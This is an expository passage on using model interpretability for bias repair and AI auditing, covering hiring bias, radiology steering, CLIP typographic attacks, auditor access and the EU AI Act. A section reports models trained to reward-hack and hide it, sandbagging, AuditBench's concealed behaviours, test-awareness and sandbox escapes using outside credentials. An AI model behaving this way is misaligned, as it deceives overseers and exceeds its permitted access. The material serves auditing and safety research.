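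The experiment on hallucination (false information that a model makes up) also used a threshold. If two features for financial language accounted for less than 20% of the total activation, the program retrieved passages from official filings before answering. The researchers demonstrated this with one question about the deadline for Form 8-K, which American companies file to report major events. Without retrieval, Gemma answered that the deadline was typically four business days. With retrieval, it gave the same general deadline and added exceptions and a source. The second answer is easier to check, but the first also had the deadline right. The threshold may also miss the errors a bank would most want to catch, because a confident but false statement about finance could still activate the financial features strongly.

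### Watching a model while it runs

The bias alert and the retrieval rule are both forms of monitoring, in which a program reads the activations during use and acts when they cross a threshold. Tatsat and Shater published a version of their paper on Risk.net in September 2026. In October, they discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability on a podcast (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*).

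A bank using such a monitor would need to know how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan notes are biased, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would raise 585 alerts, and only about 15% of them would be correct. Staff could still find this useful if they read every flagged note, but a bank should not treat an alert as proof of bias. Five sentences are far too few to estimate either the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The bank would need many real notes that people had labelled without seeing the monitor's results, and would have to repeat the test when it changed the model.

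### Payslips and photographs

The credit models in these studies used tabular data, and the language models used text. None of the experiments tested a financial system that processes images, such as an identity check that compares a selfie with a passport, a program that reads payslips, or an insurance model that estimates damage from photographs.

Activation patching could, in principle, help audit a payslip reader built on a vision-language model. An auditor could run the model on two copies of a payslip that differ only in the printed income, for example €2,000 and €3,000, and copy the activations at the figure's positions from one run into the other. If the model's answer changes to match the income on the other payslip, it is reading the income from that part of the page. The auditor could then change only the employer's logo to check whether a better-known employer raises the model's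 income estimate.

An auditor could test the insurance model with images of the same damaged car in front of an expensive house and a cheap one. If the estimates differed, the auditor would know from the outputs alone that the model was using the background. Looking inside the model would become useful if nobody could tell which part of the background had changed the estimate.

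## Once a biased feature is found, can it be removed?

A developer can collect better data and retrain a biased model, but this is expensive, and data without the bias may not exist. Researchers have therefore tried to repair trained models by changing their internals. They can keep only the neurons they trust and refit the last layer, project a concept's direction out of the activations, or steer the model.

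### Choosing neurons that ignore the background

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes an experiment in which MAIA, the agent that designs its own tests of neurons, helped repair an image classifier that had learned a shortcut. The classifier distinguished labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In its training pictures, each breed tended to appear against a certain background, such as snow or jungle, but the test pictures changed these pairings.

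The last layer of the classifier scores each breed with a weighted sum of the activations of 512 neurons.

Suppose one neuron responds to labradors and another to snow, and training has given them weights of 1 and 1.5 in the labrador score. If each activation is either 0 or 1, a labrador on a beach scores 1 and a dachshund in snow scores 1.5. If the researchers drop the snow neuron and refit the weights, the refitted layer has to rely on the labrador neuron, even if every labrador in the data still stands in snow.

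The repair had three steps:

1. A standard statistical method picked 50 informative neurons, using pictures with the same biased pairings as the training set.
2. MAIA tested each of the 50, often by generating different breeds in different settings. It kept a neuron only if the neuron responded to a single breed whatever the setting, and 22 passed.
3. The researchers fitted a new last layer to those 22 neurons, again using the biased pictures.

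| Neurons used | Pictures used for refitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original model) | None | 0.731 |
| 50 chosen statistically | Biased | 0.779 |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | Biased | 0.705 |
| 22 chosen statistically | Biased | 0.757 |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Biased | 0.837 |
| 147 chosen statistically | Balanced | 0.830 |
| 22 chosen statistically | Balanced | 0.865 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from cutting the 512 neurons to 50, before MAIA chose 22 of them. MAIA's choices still mattered, because the other sets of 22 chosen without balanced pictures did worse than the full 50.

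The balanced sets contained only 320 pictures each, yet they produced a better set of 22 neurons than MAIA did. A developer who knows that backgrounds are the problem would probably do better to collect a few hundred balanced pictures than to use MAIA. MAIA would be more valuable if nobody knew which cue to balance, but the experiment did not quite test that. MAIA's instructions did not name the shortcut, but they listed the five backgrounds and defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog. The dataset came from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA made its test pictures with version 1.5, so the method may work less well on photographs.

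### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of whole neurons. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

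The researchers identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
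|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. Refitting the classifier on the original biographies, in which gender still predicted every label, did not bring the bias back because the main gender features were gone. People could not interpret neurons well enough to choose by hand which ones to remove, so the researchers used the balanced biographies to choose them. Even so, removing neurons worked less well than removing features.

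This is good evidence that people can remove an unwanted cue by reading features, without any data that separates the cue from the right answer. But it covers only one pair of professions and a very small model, and Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well.

Removal can also fail if too many features carry the same information. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes removing 20 gender features from classifiers for four pairs of professions. One way of combining several SAEs did worse than the simpler methods, possibly because it produced more than 20 similar gender features, so removing 20 left some in place. The choice of features also still depends on human judgement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test with a newer method, but researchers again picked the gender features by hand.

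### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Projection removes a concept without an SAE. If x is the list of activations and u is the concept's direction, scaled to a length of 1, then

x′ = x − (x · u)u

The dot product x · u is the strength of the concept. Subtracting (x · u)u from x reduces that strength to zero and doesn't change anything at right angles to u.

Suppose a layer of the invented hiring software has two neurons, and the direction for gender is (0.6, 0.8). A woman's recording produces activations of (2, 1). The strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the new activations are

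(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

A man's otherwise identical recording produces (0.2, −1.4), with a strength of −1. Projection turns this into (0.8, −0.6) as well, so the later layers now process both applicants' recordings identically.

To find u, researchers can train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations and use the direction it relies on. After that direction is removed, a new classifier can often still recover the attribute from other directions, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeat the procedure in *Null It Out*. A simpler choice for u is the difference between the two groups' average activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection using this difference removed gender information from word representations about as well as 35 repeated ones, and changed the other information less.

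*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the smallest change to activations that makes their average the same for both groups. After this change, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula. A non-linear classifier may still succeed, and the guarantee may not hold on new data.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

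Earlier studies found that telling a language model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated these tests with more realistic prompts. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

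In the simple version, four different anti-bias instructions kept the differences in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the differences rose to as much as 12 points despite the same instructions. Every model that became biased favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's company description had little effect.

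The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An outcome audit, which compared decisions for matched résumés, did expose the bias.

For the repair, Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples. They did not set the strength of each direction to zero, because this severely damaged some models. They moved it to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

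x′ = x − (x · u − b)u

If the midpoint in the earlier example were 0.5, both applicants would end up at (1.1, −0.2). The researchers applied this change in every layer while the model read the résumé. In the open models, whose activations they could edit, the differences typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points.

They also tested a case without names, where models could still infer race from membership of a college alumni group. Some groups were at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others were at Georgetown or Emory. Removing the directions reduced bias here too, even though they came from examples with explicit demographic signals. Hiding names would not have reduced it. The colleges may also have signalled things other than race.

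The intervention lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure whether a model chooses good employees, so an employer would have to check that separately. The bias tests covered only two races and two genders, and usually left out detailed job descriptions.

### When the cue is related to the right answer

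Removal becomes harder when an unwanted cue is related to what the model should predict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studied this problem with chest X-rays. The goal was to let hospitals share a model's activations for diagnosing collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Chest tubes are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the two often occur together.

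Suppose that one neuron tracks collapsed lungs perfectly and another tracks tubes, in 100 patients:

| Patients | Number | Lung neuron | Tube neuron | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and tube | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tube only | 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The average activations are (0.8, 1) with a tube and (0.2, 0) without one. Removing the difference between them, (0.6, 1), leaves one number for each patient, proportional to the lung activation minus 0.6 times the tube activation.

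This number averages 0.2 both with and without a tube, so an auditor who compared all the patients would conclude that the repair had worked. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the value is 0.4 for those with a tube and 1 for those without, so it still separates the two groups perfectly. The repair has also made diagnosis harder, because a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube used to differ from a patient with neither by 1 on the lung neuron, and now they differ by only 0.4, which noise could more easily hide.

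He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the cue and the right answer are associated. Equalising the averages over everyone then either destroys the linear signal for the right answer or leaves the cue readable among people with the same answer. After they applied LEACE to real chest X-rays, they could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative removes only the difference within each diagnosis. In the example, this would erase the tube neuron and leave the lung neuron intact. On real X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage. But it requires labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and the diagnosis can still be used to predict who is likely to have a tube.

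A lender faces the same choice with income, since erasing it could make predictions of repayment less accurate, while keeping it leaves a proxy for group membership in place.

### Steering radiology reports

Steering can remove a concept, as projection does, but it can also strengthen one. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE if the activations are standardised first.

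In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (May 2026), Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues used steering to correct errors in chest X-ray reports rather than demographic bias. They trained SAEs on each of three medical vision-language models, RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. For each layer they planned to steer, they picked the roughly 500 features whose activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They removed each feature in turn and counted the errors in 100 new reports. If removing a feature reduced errors, they set its activation to zero during use, and if removing it increased errors, they doubled its activation.

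An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing them with its output would add new errors. The researchers added only the difference that their edits made:

h′ = h + α[decode(z′) − decode(z)]

Here h denotes the original activations, z and z′ are the SAE features before and after editing, and α controls the strength of the edit. The reconstruction error appears in both terms, so it cancels out.

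A combined score for report quality rose by 5.4% for RadVLM, 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne, relative to each model's starting score. But RadVLM's total number of clinically significant errors also rose, from 15,379 to 16,014 across 3,314 reports.

| Error in RadVLM's reports | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
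| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |

The score could improve because of how its largest component, GREEN, treats errors:

GREEN = correct findings / (correct findings + significant errors)

A report with one correct finding and three missing ones scores 1/4. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has four errors instead of three, but its score rises to 2/6. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. A false finding could still send a patient for an unnecessary test, so a hospital should look at missing and false findings separately. On a second dataset, the same edits reduced RadVLM's total errors by 713, so the trade-off also depends on the X-rays.

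The features linked to good reports had similar effects in all three models, but those linked to errors differed much more. A developer therefore could not simply copy the list of features to suppress from one model to another.

### Fair in one hospital, unfair in the next

Even a successful repair may not last when a model is used in a new place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from Boston, some with methods that remove demographic shortcuts during training. They tested the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. They measured fairness mainly by how much the share of ill patients whose illness a model missed differed between groups.

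Without a repair, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults was about 20 percentage points for an enlarged heart. Several of the training methods closed it on the Boston data with little loss in AUC. But when the task was to recognise X-rays with no disease, fairer models had lower precision, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities varied more across groups.

A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. The researchers compared the two across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was only weakly positive. But when the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation was 0.98.

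One model, trained on data from Stanford, wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Medical images reveal race and other attributes, so Yang and colleagues trained probes to measure how much demographic information each model's activations contained. Choosing the models whose activations contained the least of this information led to smaller gaps in error rates at other hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital in Boston. This result is an average over 42 settings, so a hospital would still have to measure the error rates for its own patients.

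Removing all demographic information is not always right. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, and a model that ignored it could make worse predictions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect, but they note that such effects can be indirect and can vary between places and over time.

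## Can internal evidence reveal unsafe behaviour in general-purpose models?

Unlike the researchers who removed race and gender from hiring decisions, an auditor who checks a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, for unsafe behaviour may not know what behaviour to look for or when it would appear.

A bias audit compares average results for groups, so a few hundred cases can expose a large gap. Unsafe behaviour may be serious even if it happens in one conversation in 10,000. At that rate, an auditor who tests 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would have to test about 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%.

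These figures also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the model misbehaves only with certain users, or behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the misbehaviour may never appear in the audit, and running more of the same tests will not help.

Examining a model's activations could help if they reveal a hidden tendency during ordinary conversations. But the auditor still has to run the model on some input, and a feature tied to a rare situation may stay inactive until that situation arises.

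### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model with various auditing tools. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

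The exercise showed that people can uncover a concealed objective in a language model, since three of the four teams did so, but it did not measure how much any one tool contributed. The teams could not try again with different tools because they already knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In that exercise, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging.

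### Internal tools against plain questioning

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same investigation with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess:

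14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could question the model being tested in an ordinary chat in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The table gives some of the success rates.

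| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs, not its activations. Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. All three require more control than a normal chat window offers. In the versions shown here, a second language model generated many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary questioning.

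The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were taught with documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those taught with documents and 3.8 points for those taught with conversations. Steering towards honesty did worst overall because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

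The SAE tool ran each model on 50 general questions, listed the strongest features at each position in the text, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. It helped little overall, but it was useful for one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask that model about AI policy, and the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With two of the output-only tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs.

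None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Three of the five, including the SAE, read activations only from general questions, which may not have triggered the behaviour. User sampling worked much better because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and succeeded in at least 14 of 16 runs.

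Useful internal evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model hid that it wrote programs to pass specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then asked general questions about coding puzzles. A more capable investigator might have understood the clue, so the low SAE score partly reflects how well Haiku used the tool.

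AuditBench may also be easier than a real audit. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model separately, and such narrow training can leave clear traces in the model's activations. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces. The benchmark covers only text, so it does not test whether internal tools can find a behaviour that only certain images trigger.

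### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers also use internal tools on models they are about to release and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a wide-ranging assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. These included features named "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

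The main finding, from *Section 4a* in the same set of summaries, is that the internal tools regularly found active representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation when Mythos Preview misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Occasionally, the model also seemed to consider, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

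Internal evidence could help an auditor tell a deliberate violation from an accident. However, a feature labelled "concealment" might also be active when a model writes a detective story or hides a password for a good reason. The auditor would need to know how often the feature is active during harmless tasks, and whether suppressing it changes what the model does.

Auditors can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which requires no access to activations. This can miss bias, as when Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decisions without ever mentioning race or gender. If written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, as OpenAI reported of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, auditors have more reason to examine activations, though activations do not become any easier to interpret.

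Internal tools can also help detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looks for signs of this in the model's activations, suppresses them and checks whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves worse, the ordinary tests were probably too favourable. An auditor would also need to suppress unrelated directions in the activations as a control.

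On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

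The company had also tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is supposed to stay within. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement could come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic uses interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the models' behaviour in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts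 may be harder to find than it expects.

The internal findings described here concern the models' actions and written reasoning, not how they handle images. They also come from a developer studying its own models, so others would have to be able to check them before they could count as audit evidence.

### Finding the parts of CLIP that read text

The evidence on images comes mainly from typographic attacks, in which written words make CLIP misclassify a picture. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced this weakness to particular attention heads. CLIP divides an image into patches and gathers information from them in an entry called the class token, which represents the whole image. For each head, the researchers measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches goes to those with writing:

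text share = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to patches with text and 0.1 to the others, its text share is 0.75. The researchers calculated each head's average share on 10,000 photographs with added text. They then went through the heads from the highest share down, blocking each one from passing information to the class token and keeping the block if it improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had not helped.

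Hufe and colleagues switched off at most 10.1% of the attention heads in five CLIP models, which raised accuracy on one set of attacked pictures by 17 to 22 percentage points. They could also make the attacks stronger or weaker by changing how much attention these heads gave to the image patches, which is good evidence that the heads help cause the errors.

Misleading text in images can also affect medical models. Adding misleading labels to the images given to WhyLesionCLIP, a skin-lesion model based on CLIP, reduced its accuracy by up to 22.1 points. Switching off the text-reading heads recovered up to 19.3 points.

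This method needs labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network similar to an SAE to find separate features for each head. The images that most activate a feature for an object, such as a duck, look alike, while those for a feature that responds to writing may include a book cover, a watermark and a clock face. The program therefore selects heads whose features have unusually dissimilar images and redirects their attention away from the image patches. An adaptive version does this only when a head's output is unusually strong.

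The table compares average accuracy across five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra token to put before the class name and does not look for particular heads.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 attacks | Sticky-note attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
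| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% |

The sticky-note set has only 171 pictures. Dyslexify reports higher figures for its own method, with 68.5% on RTA-100 and 70.7% on the sticky notes. In the largest CLIP model, the non-adaptive version lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 3 points, more than its average loss across models, while the adaptive version lowered it by 0.4.

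A simpler method, which uses gradients to rank the heads without learning any features, predicted which heads mattered almost as well. Its rankings correlated with the measured effects at 0.65 in a small CLIP model and 0.40 in a larger one, compared with 0.71 and 0.40 for the new method. However, the simpler method needs pictures with added text.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in the small model, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words. The heads therefore seem to detect the shapes of writing, whether or not the letters form words. A defence that suppresses them could also make CLIP worse at reading a road sign or a medicine label, and the adaptive version may treat harmless writing as an attack. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger of being misled by text outweighs the value of reading it.

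These defences may not protect a chatbot built on CLIP. LLaVA, for example, uses information from the image patches as well as the class token, so text in an image could still influence its answers. Liu and colleagues found similar text features in the vision components of three newer models, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. One InternVL feature was active for typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. These examples show only what activates the features. The PaliGemma 2 experiment, in which removing single features made image-based attacks less successful, came closer to an audit of a whole model.

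### When many models and tools work together

Even a full explanation of one model may not show why a system containing several models failed. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examine systems in which AI agents plan tasks, share memory, exchange messages and use outside tools. They accept that existing methods can explain parts of such a system, such as the model that interprets images, but argue that these explanations together do not explain the whole system.

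A company might use three AI agents to pay its bills. The first misreads an invoice for €1,000 as €7,000, the second approves it and the third sends the money. A heat map might show which pixels the first agent used, attention scores might show which words influenced the second, and a log would record the third agent's payment. Zhu and colleagues point out that an auditor has no common scale for comparing these kinds of evidence. An early mistake may also cause no visible problem until several steps later, and a busy system may handle many requests at once.

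Shapley values do not help an auditor find which agent made the mistake on a particular invoice. If a payment succeeds only when all three agents work, the formula gives each agent one-third of the credit.

Zhu and colleagues want new tools that trace causes across a whole sequence of actions, and suggest testing them on systems with planted faults. Their paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how often explanations of single components fail in practice. Such explanations could still be useful once the auditor knows where to look. If the company had saved every message between the agents, the auditor could correct one message at a time and rerun the later steps, much as activation patching replaces one activation. If correcting the first agent's message prevented the wrong payment, the auditor could examine that agent's model to learn why it misread the invoice.

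According to Zhu and colleagues, however, few systems in use keep such detailed records. The agents might also respond differently in the second run, so the auditor would have to repeat that run several times before blaming the first agent.

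## What do laws and auditors require, and would evidence from inside a model meet it?

A bank that refuses a loan may have to give the applicant its reasons, show a supervisor that its credit model predicts default, and open its records to an auditor. These duties call for different evidence. Reasons explain one decision, while proof of performance covers results over many cases. Most current rules require reasons or proof of performance, and hardly any require knowing which calculations inside the model produced the results. An auditor who wants to know that anyway first needs access to the model.

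### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the following levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own queries | Run test sets, compare groups, alter inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or activations | Depends on what the developer provides |
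| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, without copying its weights | Train probes, patch activations, retrain the model |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | All of this, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the rest of the scale. An auditor who has all of a skin classifier's weights may still not know that its developer trained it only on images of light skin.

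Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer.

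With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is usually faster than guessing. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a harmful ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards.

Their case for interpretability is weaker. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable language model will almost certainly represent what the user has just told it, so an auditor would rarely get this result. A classifier that could tell would prove little,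 because a model can represent a user's politics without changing its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than stronger access, and reflect how the system would behave in practice. The tests show that behavior only for the inputs the auditor tries.

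Later evidence partly supports both sides. In AuditBench, the test with hidden behaviours, the most successful tools used only outputs, but they needed more control over the model than an ordinary chat window offers. Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier research and did not run such a comparison. Their argument for access to training data and for retraining therefore seems stronger than their argument for interpretability tools.

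### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Weights are valuable, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study a model without taking it away. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's programs there. Auditors could write these programs using a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Such an interface needs careful design, because some harmless-looking numbers reveal the weights. Suppose it returns both a neuron's activation and the product of that activation with the next weight:

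weight = product / activation

If the product of a weight and an activation is 0.6 and the activation is 2, the weight is 0.3. An auditor who repeated this calculation for every connection could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

Auditors could also work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

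The reply on cost is weaker. Good documentation can save an auditor weeks or months of finding the right settings for retraining, and gradients make some searches cheaper. But on-site work is expensive, and Gomez and colleagues expected audits of the model itself to cost more than audits of access controls or governance. Interpreting the results also costs money, and it is slow if specialists must check thousands of features or images.

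### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| New date | Systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which Annex III of the act lists | Credit scoring, recruitment, education |
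| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts, toys |

A system already in use before its compliance date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore use an old credit model for years without meeting them, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2030.

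Medical devices could still leave this timetable. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a Commission proposal to move them to a different part of Annex I, where the act's requirements apply only indirectly, through the law on each product. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery there but not medical devices.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The act's article on human oversight mentions interpretation tools as one way to help with this, but does not require any particular kind. A lender could probably comply without knowing what any neuron does, by documenting its system carefully, reporting error rates for each group and calculating Shapley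 values, which divide a score between the inputs.

Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. A medical device classed as high-risk needs approval from an independent body, which will want evidence that the device works safely. The counterfactual images from the dermatology audit could help by showing which changes in lighting to test, but approval would still depend on the test results.

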